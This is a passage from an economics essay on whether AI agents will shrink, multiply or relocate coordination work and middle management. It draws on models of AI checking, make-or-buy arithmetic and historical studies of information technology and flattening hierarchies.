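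Kai-Fu Lee (2026), in his October *Financial Times* commentary *AI agents need middle managers too*, argues that the roles built to move and reconcile corporate information, including middle management, must change when the cost of that work collapses. His August essay describes the role he wants companies to create, which he calls the "directly responsible individual", the same title Block uses. This person answers for a business metric, works across departments and directs a group of AI workers. Lee suggests that in a start-up, 70–80% of the core members might do this job, with no middle layer. He says large established companies should move their best middle managers into the role step by step, to keep what the organization has learned and avoid chaos.

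Lee and Dorsey therefore agree about the organization chart. Lee's start-up has hardly any managers by title, but perhaps three quarters of its core staff spend their days managing. *To Thrive in the AI Era, Companies Need Agent Managers* (Suraj Srinivasan and Vivienne Wei, 2026) proposes giving this work its own job title, as the software industry did with product managers. Employment data would be needed to tell whether many such jobs are appearing. One business leader quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Lessons from Chinese business leaders about integrating AI in the workplace* has seen companies bring back experienced workers to guide AI-enabled work, because they supply context and judgment that automating single tasks does not.

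One reply is that agents can check other agents. In a February newsletter, the consultancy McKinsey (2026) expects managers to set guardrails and intervene only where human judgment matters. People would stay "in the loop" for some work, approving outputs, and move "above the loop" for other work, watching over a system that runs without them. This shifts labor from handling each act to a fixed amount of oversight, which favors firms with a lot of similar work to spread it over.

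A checking agent, like any second reviewer, is more useful if it makes different mistakes from the agent it checks. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its tasks wrong and a second agent catches 80% of errors of any kind. Then 2% of tasks still contain an error, and a third agent of the same quality reduces this to 0.4%. Now suppose all the agents share half of the first agent's errors, perhaps because they run on the same model, and so can't catch them. The second agent then leaves 6% of tasks wrong and the third leaves 5.2%, and adding more checkers can't bring the rate below 5%. An agent also can't take the blame in front of a customer or a regulator, so a person stays responsible even when no person looks at the work.

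### A model with compulsory checking

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Fasheng Xu, Jing Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds fallible AI to Garicano's knowledge hierarchy. The firm in the model has workers and experts, who represent middle managers handling exceptions and checking quality. Problem difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A worker with knowledge *x* solves every problem up to difficulty *x* and takes the rest to an expert, who spends a fraction *t*c of a period on each. The span of control, or number of workers per expert, is then 1/(*t*c(1 − *x*)), as in Garicano's model.

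More knowledgeable workers ask less but cost more, since the wage is *w* + ½*kx*², where *w* pays for time and *k* sets the price of knowledge. The firm's best choice is

*x* = (*k* + 2*w*)*t*c/2*k*

In one of the paper's examples, where *k* is 0.8, *w* is 0.25 and *t*c is 0.5, workers solve about 41% of problems alone, and every 1,000 workers need 297 experts.

Next, AI takes over every problem up to difficulty *r* and gets a share *h* of them wrong. Its wrong answers look like its right ones, and a single error can cost far more than the task is worth. So the firm has a worker check every output, which takes *t*v of a period, and redo the wrong ones, which takes *t*r. Each problem now takes a worker *t*v + *h* × *t*r of a period, on average, instead of a whole one. The firm saves labor if that sum is below 1, so *h* must be below (1 − *t*v)/*t*r. With the illustration's values of 0.4 and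 0.8, the threshold is 75%, so an AI that is wrong 70% of the time would still be worth using on problems the firm's workers could already solve. For harder problems the threshold is lower, because the firm has to pay for workers who know enough to check the answers.

The firm also responds by hiring better workers. It needs fewer of them, so it pays less in total for each bit of extra knowledge, and workers who know more ask the experts less. With an error rate of 20%, the formulas give the following numbers for a firm that solves 1,000 problems per period:

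| Share of problems given to AI | Workers | Workers' time spent checking (full-time equivalents) | Experts | Span of control | Experts plus checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 297 | 3.37 | 297 |
| 20% | 912 | 80 | 277 | 3.29 | 357 |
| 40% | 824 | 160 | 253 | 3.25 | 413 |
| 60% | 736 | 240 | 200 | 3.68 | 440 |
| 80% | 648 | 320 | 100 | 6.48 | 420 |

As Xu and colleagues say, the span narrows and then widens, but the narrowing is tiny and happens because the firm sheds workers faster than experts. It isn't evidence of a growing need for managers, since the number of experts falls throughout.

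The last column is much better evidence for the multiplying side. The time that experts spend answering questions and workers spend checking AI rises by almost half, and its share of the firm's labor rises from 23% at the top of the table to 56% at the bottom. A count of managers would miss this, because the firm cuts two thirds of them while the people left spend most of their time on coordination. Greater accuracy hardly changes the result. The checking column would be the same even with an error rate of zero, because the firm in the model checks everything regardless.

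AI can also assist a worker on problems the worker could not solve alone. The worker can't judge the answer, so an expert has to check it. This saves the expert time only if *h* is below 1 − *t*v/*t*c. If answering a question takes an expert 30 minutes and checking the AI's answer takes 24, the AI saves time only if it is wrong less than 20% of the time, a far stricter limit than 75%. The firm also hires less knowledgeable workers, because the assistant makes up for what they don't know, and these workers need the experts more often.

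The result that should worry Dorsey and Botha is for the case where AI answers workers' questions in place of a manager and an expert checks each piece of work it guides. Block wants its world model to do something close to this, but without the checking. With the paper's values for this case (*t*c = 0.8, *t*v = 0.3) and an error rate of 10%, the firm adopts the system once AI can handle about 48% of all problems. It then replaces workers who could solve 65% of problems alone with cheaper ones who can solve 31%. The number of experts per 1,000 workers rises from 280 to 481, so the span falls from 3.6 workers per expert to 2.1. The number of experts doesn't return to its starting level until AI can handle 96% of problems.

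The jump happens only if the firm replaces its workers with cheaper ones. A firm that kept its existing workers would need fewer experts as soon as the AI could solve problems that its workers couldn't. So the prediction applies best to companies that hire cheaper people because of AI, such as a call center with high turnover, and poorly to a hospital full of licensed staff.

Xu and colleagues say the span narrows before it widens in all the deployments they study, but their formulas imply this only under certain conditions. The span narrows first only if workers start out able to solve fewer than half of all problems when AI takes over the easy ones, or more than half when AI assists them, so the same firm can't go through both dips. Xu and colleagues also cite research that found junior employment fell in the occupations most exposed to AI while senior employment held steady or rose. That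 fits a narrowing span, though it would also fit a hiring freeze.

The most useful reply to the model is that firms don't have to check everything. If a check always finds the error, it is worth making when

*h* × (cost of an uncaught error) > cost of a check

If a human check costs $10 and an error costs $1,000, checking is worthwhile when the AI is wrong more than 1% of the time. That threshold rises to 50% for an internal newsletter, where a mistake costs perhaps $20 in embarrassment, and falls to 0.01% for a loan decision that could lose $100,000. An agent with a 2% error rate would therefore need a human checker for the loans but not for the newsletter. How long real checks take has to be measured, and the law requires some checks whatever they cost.

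### A dozen agents that don't connect

Departments usually buy agents for themselves. Lee describes companies that spend a year installing whatever their software suppliers recommend and end up with a dozen or more specialized agents that can't exchange data. One tidies meeting notes, another drafts contracts and another summarizes reports, but none can connect finance, supply chain, sales and customer service.

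When departments run their own agents, someone has to reconcile the results. If sales and finance each have an agent that forecasts revenue, and one counts an order when the customer signs while the other waits until the customer pays, the forecasts will differ. People will meet every month to find out why. Each department gets the benefit of its own agent but leaves much of the reconciling to others, so it buys too many agents. Each agent also needs its own access rights, security review and supplier contract.

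Adding agents is easy, but according to Schneier on Security's *AI & Humans* (2026), it is hard to give each one meaningful work that complements what the others do, which is the old management problem of delegation.

The usual remedy for overlap between agents is a central platform, and whether it saves time depends on how many agents overlap. Suppose one pair of agents in six does overlapping work, and reconciling each such pair takes 10 hours a month. Suppose also that a shared platform takes 320 hours a month to run, plus 5 for each agent connected to it. With 12 agents there are 66 pairs, so reconciling takes 110 hours a month and the platform would take 380. With 24 agents there are 276 pairs, so reconciling takes 460 hours and the platform would take 440. Companies may therefore be sensible to let departments run their own agents at first, and later find that reconciling them takes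 more time than a platform would.

Agents could do much of the reconciling themselves, which is a stronger objection here than it is for checking. An agent that can read both forecasts can find the orders that only one of them counts. But someone senior has to choose which definition the company should use, because sales and finance each prefer the one that makes them look better. After that, the meeting doesn't need to happen every month.

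### How much people still have to check

Suppose a department's managers spend half an hour assigning and checking each of 1,000 pieces of work a month, or 500 hours in total. With agents, briefing takes 3 minutes per piece, a human check takes 20, and access, rules and reconciling take a fixed 150 hours a month. If output stays the same, people can check 90% of the work before coordination takes more than 500 hours. That share falls to 37.5% if output doubles, 20% if it triples and 6% if it grows fivefold.

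Managers can limit growth in output fairly quickly by refusing work. They have less control over the share of output that people must check, which depends on how serious an error would be, whether the checking agents make different mistakes from the agents they check, and where a law or a customer requires a person's signature. A marketing department could triple its output and still spend fewer hours on coordination work if people checked only one piece in ten. A bank that has to review every loan file would spend more hours, 533 against 500, even if its output didn't grow, unless agents also made each human check shorter.

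## The case that coordination will move between firms and markets

A bank that has to review every loan file could pay another company to do it. The bank's coordination hours would fall and the supplier's would rise. People who hold the third position expect many such moves, some out of firms and some into them. Their reason is that agents lower the cost of both buying services and organizing work internally, as Coase argued the telephone did.

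In *The Myth of the Flattening Hierarchy*, the economist Peter Klein (2013) disputed the popular belief that information technology and globalization had made the corporate hierarchy obsolete. He argued that such changes alter the cost of governing work both inside and outside a firm, so their net effect on the size and structure of firms is ambiguous. His objection applies equally to AI agents. To show that agents will move work from firms to markets, it isn't enough to show that they make buying cheaper, because they may make managing cheaper by as much.

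### One payroll, two ways to run it

Suppose a company pays 5,000 employees monthly, which makes 60,000 payslips a year. An internal team has fixed costs of $300,000 a year for software, a manager and someone who knows the tax rules. Each payslip adds $5, so the total is $600,000. An outside service charges $8 a payslip, and the company's own staff spend $170,000 worth of time a year choosing, negotiating with and monitoring it. That comes to $650,000, so the company keeps its team.

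Then both sides start using agents. The table assumes that every cost on one side falls by the same percentage.

| | Internal team | Outside service | Cheaper for this company | Size at which an internal team becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | $600,000 | $650,000 | Internal | 3,600 employees |
| Both fall by 50% | $300,000 | $325,000 | Internal | 3,600 employees |
| Internal falls by 50%, outside by 60% | $300,000 | $260,000 | Outside | 9,800 employees |
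| Internal falls by 60%, outside by 50% | $240,000 | $325,000 | Internal | 1,500 employees |

The last column adapts a rule from Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, a study of legal services. A company should do a category of work itself once its yearly volume reaches

*F*/(*p* − *c*)

where *F* is the fixed cost of keeping the capability in-house, *p* is the outside price per unit and *c* is the internal cost per unit. The payroll buyer has fixed costs too, so *F* here is the gap between the two, $130,000. Dividing by $3 gives about 43,300 payslips, or 3,600 employees.

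Companies have a reason to switch between internal and outside payroll only when the costs of one fall more than the costs of the other. If all costs halve, both parts of the fraction halve, so the break-even company size stays the same even though payroll costs half as much. If the outside service's costs fall slightly more, it wins every company with between 3,600 and 9,800 employees. If the internal team's costs fall more by the same margin, companies with as few as 1,500 employees bring payroll back in.

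### Cheaper buying

Most of the buyer's $170,000 pays for tasks that agents may do well. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents could do the work that creates transaction costs at very low marginal cost. A purchasing officer might ask three payroll services for quotes and negotiate with one. An agent could ask sixty, read every contract and negotiate with all of them at once, starting a year before the old contract ends, because it is limited by computing power, not time.

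Some of this gain would disappear once everybody did it. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, where AI makes tailored letters easy to write and employers then have to screen many more of them. Payroll services that receive twenty times as many requests might charge for quotes, or answer only buyers they know. Sellers may also make their prices harder to compare. Price differences between sellers largely survived the internet, though many economists had expected it to eliminate them.

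Agents also handle some purchases more easily than others. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a home seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer cares about dozens of things and can't easily list them all. By that reasoning, firms should outsource a standard service like payroll sooner than the design of a bonus scheme. The chapter is mainly about consumers, though, and its remarks on what firms will make or buy extend Coase's reasoning without a model or data. One author works for Amazon.

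In *The Headless Firm* (2026), Tassilo Klein and Sebastian Wieczorek, founders of a company that builds infrastructure for businesses run on agents, Mantix, offer a model shaped like an hourglass. At the wide top, an employee states what she wants, and software generates whatever screen she needs. At the wide bottom, many small suppliers compete to do the work with specialized agents. The narrow waist is a layer of shared protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which passes requests down, enforces permissions and checks results. Klein and Wieczorek call the firm "headless" because this layer separates what the user sees from whoever does the work.

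The model splits the cost of coordination into three parts:

total coordination cost = integration + verification + governance

Integration means keeping the suppliers' systems connected. If every supplier has to connect to every other, the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of suppliers, whereas with a shared protocol each supplier connects once. Klein and Wieczorek assume that governance, such as audits and policy checks, costs the same per task either way. The outcome then depends on verification, which for one task costs

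*bk*ᵞ + *dqk*²

Here *k* is the number of suppliers in the task, *q* is the chance that someone has to reconcile their results with one another, and *b* and *d* are the costs of the two kinds of check. The exponent *γ* is below 1 if checkers can reuse the same tests for many suppliers.

If *b* and *d* are $1 and *γ* is 0.5, a task with four suppliers costs $2.80 to verify when their results need reconciling one time in twenty. Payroll costs $18 to verify because hours, tax, benefits and bank transfers have to agree every time. With eight suppliers, the cost is about $6 if results need reconciling one time in twenty and about $67 if they need it every time.

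Klein and Wieczorek say the hourglass is stable only if verification per task grows more slowly than the number of suppliers involved. The example does not meet this condition even when reconciling is rare, because doubling the suppliers more than doubles the verification. The design therefore suits tasks that need few suppliers, or whose results stand alone, such as market research. Klein and Wieczorek accept that it fails for core ledgers and safety-critical systems.

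Klein and Wieczorek make two predictions that companies could check against their engineers' time records. In a mature hourglass, connecting one more supplier should take about the same work however many the company already has. Without a shared protocol, the eleventh supplier might need ten new connections and the hundred-and-first a hundred. Coordination cost per task should also stay roughly flat as the number of suppliers grows. A sharp rise would mean that the hourglass was collapsing and work was about to return to large integrated firms. Klein and Wieczorek leave the tests to others and offer only anecdotes, such as how little effort it takes to connect a new tool through the Model Context Protocol. They also assert that *γ* is below 1 without deriving it.

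Even if both predictions hold, coordination work may not shrink, because the total can grow with the number of tasks when each task takes the same amount of coordination.

### Bigger firms

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that most of the usual explanations for why one big firm doesn't produce everything depend on human limitations. People can pass on only so much information in a day, know things they can't put into words, and would often rather not work. Agents exchange information almost instantly, and their designers can in principle build them not to shirk. If agents do coordinate better than people, much of what has limited firms' growth would go away.

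Firms might also spread into new industries. Agents trained for one kind of work may be good at another, and a firm with low coordination costs can combine very different capabilities. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) in which firms merge to pool their capabilities or split to separate them. In the model, as the cost of combining unlike capabilities falls and different markets come to value the same ones, the economy switches suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large firms that each work across many industries. A few years without much change would therefore not rule out such a shift.

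Elsewhere in the same chapter, Hadfield and Koh stress that nobody can be sure what an agent is optimizing. This weakens the argument about shirking, because firms still have to check on their agents, and the cost of checking is one of the things that limited the size of firms.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reach a similar prediction from Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can't gather the knowledge scattered among people on the spot. Their example is a cafe franchise. If only the local manager knows what the neighborhood likes, she should own the cafe, because she then gains more from learning it. AI can extract much of that knowledge from sales records, and headquarters can then own it. After that, what matters is how much the cafes gain from acting together. Let *λ* be the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a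 manager's extra effort, and *α* the share of that value she could get on her own. Central ownership is sure to be better if

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

With *α* at 0.1, joint direction has to raise the value of her effort by more than 30%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They also warn that people will have less reason to build their own skills. That matters here because the sales records can't show a taste that no manager thought to cater to.

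Klein and Wieczorek accept that coordination will move into firms in some industries. Where knowledge is stable, as in logistics, manufacturing and routine transactions, they expect better monitoring to make firms larger. In medicine, law, compliance and software, they expect fragmentation, because a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up with new knowledge over hundreds of clients. They also argue that a firm's internal AI tools quickly fall behind the newest general-purpose models, but this is a weak reason to expect fragmentation, because a firm that rents those models gets each improvement when the specialist does.

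### What keeps work inside

Much of what a payroll clerk knows isn't in any system. She may know that one warehouse gets a night premium under an agreement nobody entered into the software. Klein and Wieczorek concede that most company processes exist only in people's memories, in sequences of clicks and in undocumented exceptions, and that their cost model can't be applied until machines can read those processes.

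They also hold two views of suppliers that are hard to reconcile. They expect suppliers to build a lasting advantage by learning from each client's emails, contracts and disputes, and they expect clients to replace poor suppliers instantly because switching costs almost nothing. But a client that leaves such a supplier loses what the supplier has learned. If moving payroll to the outside service costs $100,000, the saving of $40,000 a year shown in the third row of the table takes two and a half years to cover the move. The supplier also knows that leaving would be expensive, so it can raise its price. This is Williamson's problem of two parties who are stuck with each other. Agents could ease it by translating records from one system to another, which Klein and Wieczorek regard as possible but unproven.

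Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, raise the possibility that AI will instead weaken one reason companies keep work in-house. Companies avoid some outsourcing because they fear that a supplier will learn their secrets. That fear matters less if very capable AI lets rivals work those secrets out anyway.

Liability sets a minimum cost for using agents. Klein and Wieczorek define the cost of an agent's action as the cost of computing plus the chance of an error times the cost of that error. If one payslip in a thousand has a mistake that costs $1,000 to fix, mistakes cost an average of a dollar per payslip, however cheap computing becomes. Internal teams make mistakes too, so this alone doesn't favor either side. But *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that one firm can do a task while another answers for it. The supplier has the logs, but the employer still has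 to explain the wrong payslip to the employee and generally still owes the tax. If the company keeps a specialist on $60,000 a year to check the service, it loses the $40,000 saving. Klein and Wieczorek expect some mid-sized firms to survive as "trust boutiques", which would sell their willingness to take the blame.

### Lawyers as an early case

Legal work is a good place to look for this movement because companies already divide it between their own lawyers and outside firms. Zhang and colleagues, who work for micro1, a publisher of legal-AI benchmarks, found that the share of privately employed U.S. lawyers working outside the legal-services industry rose from 22.8% in 2010 to 28.7% in 2019 and 29.0% in 2024. So most of the shift toward in-house lawyers came before generative AI, and the share hardly changed afterwards.

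Employment may be a poor measure of where legal work is done, since in-house lawyers using AI can take on more work without new hires. In the Harbor 2025 Law Department Survey, cited by the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, 65% of corporate legal departments said they had deliberately kept work in-house over the previous two years. Still, the hundred largest U.S. law firms increased their revenue by 13% in 2025, though their hours were nearly flat, and demand grew faster at cheaper firms. Zhang and colleagues think some work is moving between outside suppliers, a trend that also began before generative AI.

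The employment figures stop in 2024, before agents could do much legal work. On Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which tests complete legal tasks, the best model met every requirement on about 7% of tasks in May 2026 and 25% in October. So the lawyer data can't show which way today's agents will move the boundary between firms and markets.

### When the work has only moved

Suppose the payroll company's managers spent 2,000 hours a year supervising, approving and checking. After the company switches to the outside service, its staff spend 600 hours a year instructing and checking the supplier. The supplier spends 1,300 hours supervising its own people and agents and dealing with this client. The company can report a 70% cut in its coordination hours, but the two firms together spend 1,900 hours, only 5% less than before.

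The firm could even report that the overhead had disappeared, because the 600 hours are now spent monitoring a contract and so count as transaction costs. The same person may be doing much the same job under a new title, vendor manager. Showing that agents have reduced coordination work requires counting overhead, transaction costs and the supplier's hours.

Counts of managers are a poor measure of this shift. If a company with 5,000 employees and 500 managers outsources a back office of 200 people, 12 of them managers, it has fewer managers, but its managerial intensity rises from 10% to 10.2%. Selling, general and administrative expenses are a better measure, since they normally still include the supplier's invoice. The error is reversed if the company buys its supplier, because its own overhead then rises by 1,300 hours although nobody is doing more coordination.

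Outsourcing can also reduce the total work. If keeping up with changes in payroll law takes 500 hours a year, a hundred companies doing it separately need 50,000 hours, while one supplier doing it for all of them needs 500. To find out whether outsourcing saved work or only moved it, a company can add the supplier's invoice to the cost of its own staff's time and compare the sum with what the internal team cost for the same number of payslips. Even if the total fell, the only reason may be that the supplier pays lower wages.

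## What earlier information technology did to managers

People made all three predictions about computers long before they made them about agents. In "Management in the 1980s", a 1958 *Harvard Business Review* article, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler expected information technology to shrink middle management, because computers would gather information and do the coordinating. Others expected computers to produce more data for middle managers to analyze and act on. In 1994, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found some evidence that information technology leads to smaller firms, which is consistent with work moving to outside suppliers.

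Later studies give each side something. They conflict less than they seem to, because they count different managers and look at different software.

### The top of large companies, 1986 to 1999

The best-known evidence that companies flattened comes from *The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2003), which used confidential data from a pay survey that the consultancy Hewitt Associates ran on senior jobs in more than 300 large U.S. companies. The companies reported who each manager's boss was, whereas Ewens and Giroud had to infer ranks from resumes. The companies also had a reason to answer carefully, since they used the survey to set their managers' pay. They were mature businesses, on average 85 years old with about 47,500 employees.

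Rajan and Wulf counted the chief executive's direct reports and the managers between the chief executive and the head of a division, the lowest manager responsible for the profit of a whole business. In the 51 companies that answered every year, the chief executive's direct reports rose from an average of 4.4 in 1986 to 7.2 in 1999, and the average number of managers in between fell from 1.58 to 1.15. In the full sample, whose members changed from year to year, direct reports rose from 4.5 to 6.7 and managers in between fell from 1.49 to 1.09.

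Growth can't explain this, because the 51 companies shrank from an average of 86,000 employees to 70,000. Mergers can't either, since direct reports still rose from 4.4 to 6.6 in companies that made no large acquisition. The average division also shrank, from about 6,000 employees to 3,600, so division heads weren't reporting to the top because their divisions had become too big. When Rajan and Wulf followed the same division head's job over time, it moved closer to the chief executive.

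The survey also shows which jobs moved up. These are averages for the 51 companies:

| Reporting directly to the chief executive | 1986 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of finance, law, human resources, public relations, planning and information technology | 2.20 | 3.43 |
| Heads of divisions and of groups of divisions | 1.23 | 2.15 |
| Chief operating officer and chief administrative officer | 0.94 | 0.67 |
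| All direct reports | 4.39 | 7.16 |

Six staff functions account for 1.2 of the 2.8 extra direct reports, more than the heads of the businesses do. The rows don't add up exactly because some jobs are missing from the table and the second row averages only over companies that reported such jobs. The most visible decline was in chief operating officers. The share of the 51 companies with one reporting to the chief executive fell from 55% to 45%. Chief executives with a chief operating officer typically had about two fewer direct reports.

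Who gained power is less clear. In 2002, General Electric split its finance arm into four units whose heads reported straight to the chief executive, Jeff Immelt. He wanted "more contact with the financial services teams", according to the business school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, which sounds more like control than delegation. Rajan and Wulf found signs of both. Chief executives dealt directly with managers further down the hierarchy, while division heads more often became officers of the company, a legal status that reflects real authority. In a revised summary of *The Flattening Firm*, they describe the change as a delegation of authority.

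Wulf later became more critical of flattening. In *The Flattened Firm: Not as Advertised* (2012), she argued that flattened firms often moved decisions to higher levels, and that most of the positions added under the chief executive were heads of functions. The table above is consistent with this. A chief executive who meets the heads of finance, law and human resources every week can settle questions that division heads used to settle.

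This evidence also does not show that computers caused the flattening. Rajan and Wulf left that test to later work, partly because good measures of firms' technology use were hard to get. They did test whether chief executives flattened their companies to make themselves harder to replace. Chief executives who dropped their chief operating officer had about half the risk of leaving at any given time, but the other evidence for this explanation was weak.

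Wulf told Knowledge at Wharton that she found competition the most convincing explanation for the flattening, because it forces companies to decide faster. She and Maria Guadalupe tested this in 2010 using the 1989 US-Canada free trade agreement, which exposed some industries to more new competition than others. In the more exposed industries, companies removed positions between the chief executive and division heads and had more people report directly to the chief executive. So some of the flattening would probably have happened without new computers.

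The savings may also have been smaller than the organization charts suggest, because flatter companies paid more for each promotion. Rajan and Wulf divided the pay gap between division heads and the chief executive by the number of ranks separating them. The gap per rank was nearly twice as large in companies whose chief executive had ten or more direct reports as in companies where the chief executive had fewer than four.

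### Software that answers questions and software that passes them up

Companies bought many kinds of technology in these years, with different effects on managers. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) separates two of them. It starts from Garicano's theory that workers decide more for themselves when answers become easier to find, and less when bosses become easier to ask.

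Bloom and colleagues illustrate this with a nurse and an ambassador. With easy access to medical information, a nurse can diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor. A century ago, an ambassador could decide even matters of war and peace because asking the government at home took too long, whereas today's ambassador takes instructions.

Bloom and colleagues studied up to 950 manufacturing plants in the United States and Europe, in firms with 50 to 5,000 employees. Interviewers phoned the plant managers and asked how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. They also asked who set the pace of work and allocated tasks on the factory floor. Workers mostly made each of these two decisions in only 11% or 12% of plants. The researchers matched the answers to a commercial database of the software each firm used.

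Two kinds of software counted as information technology. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems put a company's orders, inventory, production and finances into one database. Computer-aided design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) helps workers and engineers solve production problems. Intranets, the private data networks that connect a company's sites, counted as communication technology.

Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with ERP and less in firms with intranets. Each effect was about 0.19 standard deviations, so a firm with both systems gave its plant managers about as much autonomy as a firm with neither. The number of computers per worker had no clear effect, which fits the theory, because computers make it easier both to look things up and to ask the boss.

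On the factory floor, workers had more say where the firm used CAD/CAM, and plant managers had wider spans of control. Workers in firms with intranets seemed to have less say, but that result was too weak to distinguish from chance. The effect of CAD/CAM on spans was small. Bloom and colleagues calculate that if CAD/CAM became 60% more common, which matches the gap between American and European investment in information technology at the time, the average span would widen by 0.4%, or 0.04 people for a manager with ten direct reports. The average includes plants that would not adopt the software, so the effect on a plant that did would be larger, but the estimate gives no reason to expect spans to double.

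Firms that already delegate a lot might be more likely to adopt ERP, so Bloom and colleagues looked for something that affected adoption without affecting management. They used distance from Walldorf, Germany, the headquarters of SAP, which leads the ERP market. Continental European firms twice as far from Walldorf were about 24% less likely to have ERP. Distance predicted the use of SAP's software but not its rivals', which makes it unlikely that firms near Walldorf were just better run.

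For intranets, Bloom and colleagues used differences between countries in the price of data lines, which matter most in industries that rely on such networks. Both methods supported the original findings, but the ERP estimate was much larger than in the simple comparison, and they admit that their instruments are weaker than they would like. Their evidence is better on the direction of the effects than on the size.

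The opposite effects also help rule out other explanations. If these technologies worked mainly by letting plants coordinate directly with one another, both should have given plant managers more freedom. If they worked mainly by automating routine tasks, workers with CAD/CAM should have had less to decide, but they had more.

Easier communication also seems to add management levels. Guadalupe and Wulf, as recounted by Gulati and colleagues, found that firms that invested more in communication technology had more managerial levels, while the number of people reporting directly to the chief executive didn't change. Under Garicano's theory, the extra levels would result from workers asking more questions. Of the evidence on earlier information technology, this finding comes closest to supporting the view that AI agents will multiply coordination work.

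The evidence on firm size is mixed. Bloom and colleagues found that firms with ERP were more likely to own several plants, which they interpret as a sign that headquarters could supervise more plants. Their finding suggests larger firms, while the 1994 work suggested smaller ones. Neither finding shows conclusively whether technology moves coordination between firms and markets.

### Collaboration software

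Gulati and colleagues point out that technology can reduce the need for managers in two ways. It can help each manager supervise more people, as monitoring software does, or it can help employees work with less supervision. Only the second reliably moves decisions to lower levels of the firm.

To test the effect of needing less supervision, Gulati and colleagues studied shared project boards such as Jira and Smartsheet, which let team members see who is doing what, divide up tasks and settle details without a manager. They counted a firm as an adopter from the first year its job advertisements mentioned one of three such products. Of the 3,017 U.S. public firms in their sample, 106 had adopted by 2010 and 1,251 by 2019. They then compared 622 adopters with 941 similar firms in the same industries that never adopted, from four years before adoption to four years after.

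The share of employees who were managers fell by 0.81 percentage points more in the adopters than in the other firms. The average share was 25.2%, so this was a relative drop of about 3%, which would mean 81 fewer managers in a company with 10,000 employees. Adopters hired fewer managers for each non-manager. Their advertisements for non-managerial jobs also used 5% to 7% more words about working independently and collaborating with colleagues, which suggests that some of the managers' work passed to non-managers.

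These figures leave out first-line supervisors. When Gulati and colleagues include them, the drop is 1.7 points, about twice as large. That fits a pattern of flattening in which most of the jobs a firm cuts are at the bottom of the hierarchy.

The result has a weak spot because its measure of managerial intensity takes the number of managers from online profiles and resumes but the total number of employees from company accounts. A firm that hires thousands of warehouse workers, few of whom have online profiles, would appear to have cut its managerial intensity without changing how it manages anyone. When both numbers come from the profiles, the drop shrinks to 0.2 points and is significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard.

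In another check, Gulati and colleagues used adoption by a firm's peers to predict its own adoption, and got a drop of 6.2 points. That is about a quarter of all managers, which is hard to believe for a project board. The direction of the effect holds up across their many tests, and the main estimate of 3% is plausible, but the true effect could easily be smaller.

### AI before agents

Before AI agents, companies used AI mostly to make predictions from data, such as which customers would leave or which payments were fraudulent. Tania Babina and colleagues used resumes and job advertisements to find U.S. firms that invested in AI in the 2010s. As these firms invested more, their workforces became more educated, with a larger share of junior employees and smaller shares in middle management and senior roles. This is a correlation, and growth could produce the same pattern, because a company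 that expands quickly hires mostly junior employees whether or not it uses AI.

Ewens and Giroud also found that firms flattened their hierarchies after adopting AI. Their data cover 2016 to 2023, which includes about a year of generative AI and almost nothing people would now call an agent. The link is significant only at the 10% level, so if AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a link this strong up to one time in ten.

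A newer version of Ewens and Giroud's study, covering 3,454 firms and 18.1 million employees, puts the average firm at six layers instead of ten, which is one more reason not to take the absolute number literally. The finding about AI appears in both versions, which makes it slightly more credible.

Ewens and Giroud found that drug companies added management layers when the Covid-19 pandemic raised demand for their products. In the newer version of their paper, firms also add layers after going public and have flatter hierarchies when they face greater threats from competitors. Any effect of AI therefore has to be distinguished from fairly large changes unrelated to AI.

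### Flatter firms and more managers

Managers make up a larger share of the American workforce than they did in the 1980s, though their share should have shrunk if companies have been flattening since then. In the household survey of the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, executives, administrators and managers rose from about 11% of employed people in 1983 to nearly 15% in 1999, a period that includes all the years Rajan and Wulf studied. That category also covered accountants and some other office specialists. Under the narrower definition the bureau has used since 2003, managers rose from between 10% and 11% of employment that year to about 12% in 2022.

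A company can become flatter and have more managers at the same time. Suppose a chief executive has three direct reports: a finance head, a general counsel and a chief operating officer who supervises five division heads. Counting the chief executive, the company has nine managers. It then drops the chief operating officer and sets up departments for human resources, information technology and public relations, each with a head and two junior managers. The company is now much flatter by both of Rajan and Wulf's measures, because the chief executive has ten direct reports and nobody stands between the chief executive and the division heads, but it has 17 managers.

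Growth can also hide flattening. In the firms Gulati and colleagues studied, the number of managers rose by about 2.8% a year between 2010 and 2019, and the number of other employees by about 4.6%. At those rates, a firm that starts with 2,500 managers among 10,000 employees has about 3,200 among 14,500 nine years later. Managers' share of employees has fallen from 25% to 22%, although the firm has 700 more managers.

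That explains a rising number of managers, but not a rising national share. The national share can rise even if every firm reduces its own share of managers, as long as jobs move to firms where managers make up more of the staff. Suppose factories employ 60% of workers and offices 40%, and managers are 8% of factory staff and 20% of office staff. The overall share is 12.8%. If managers fall to 7% of factory staff and 18% of office staff, but offices now employ 60% of workers, the overall share rises to 13.6%.

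Something like this probably happened in the 2010s. Managerial intensity fell by about 0.3 points a year within the large public firms that Gulati and colleagues followed. If the national share rose anyway, the increase must have come from other employers, from jobs moving to firms with a higher share of managers, or from differences in how the sources define a manager.

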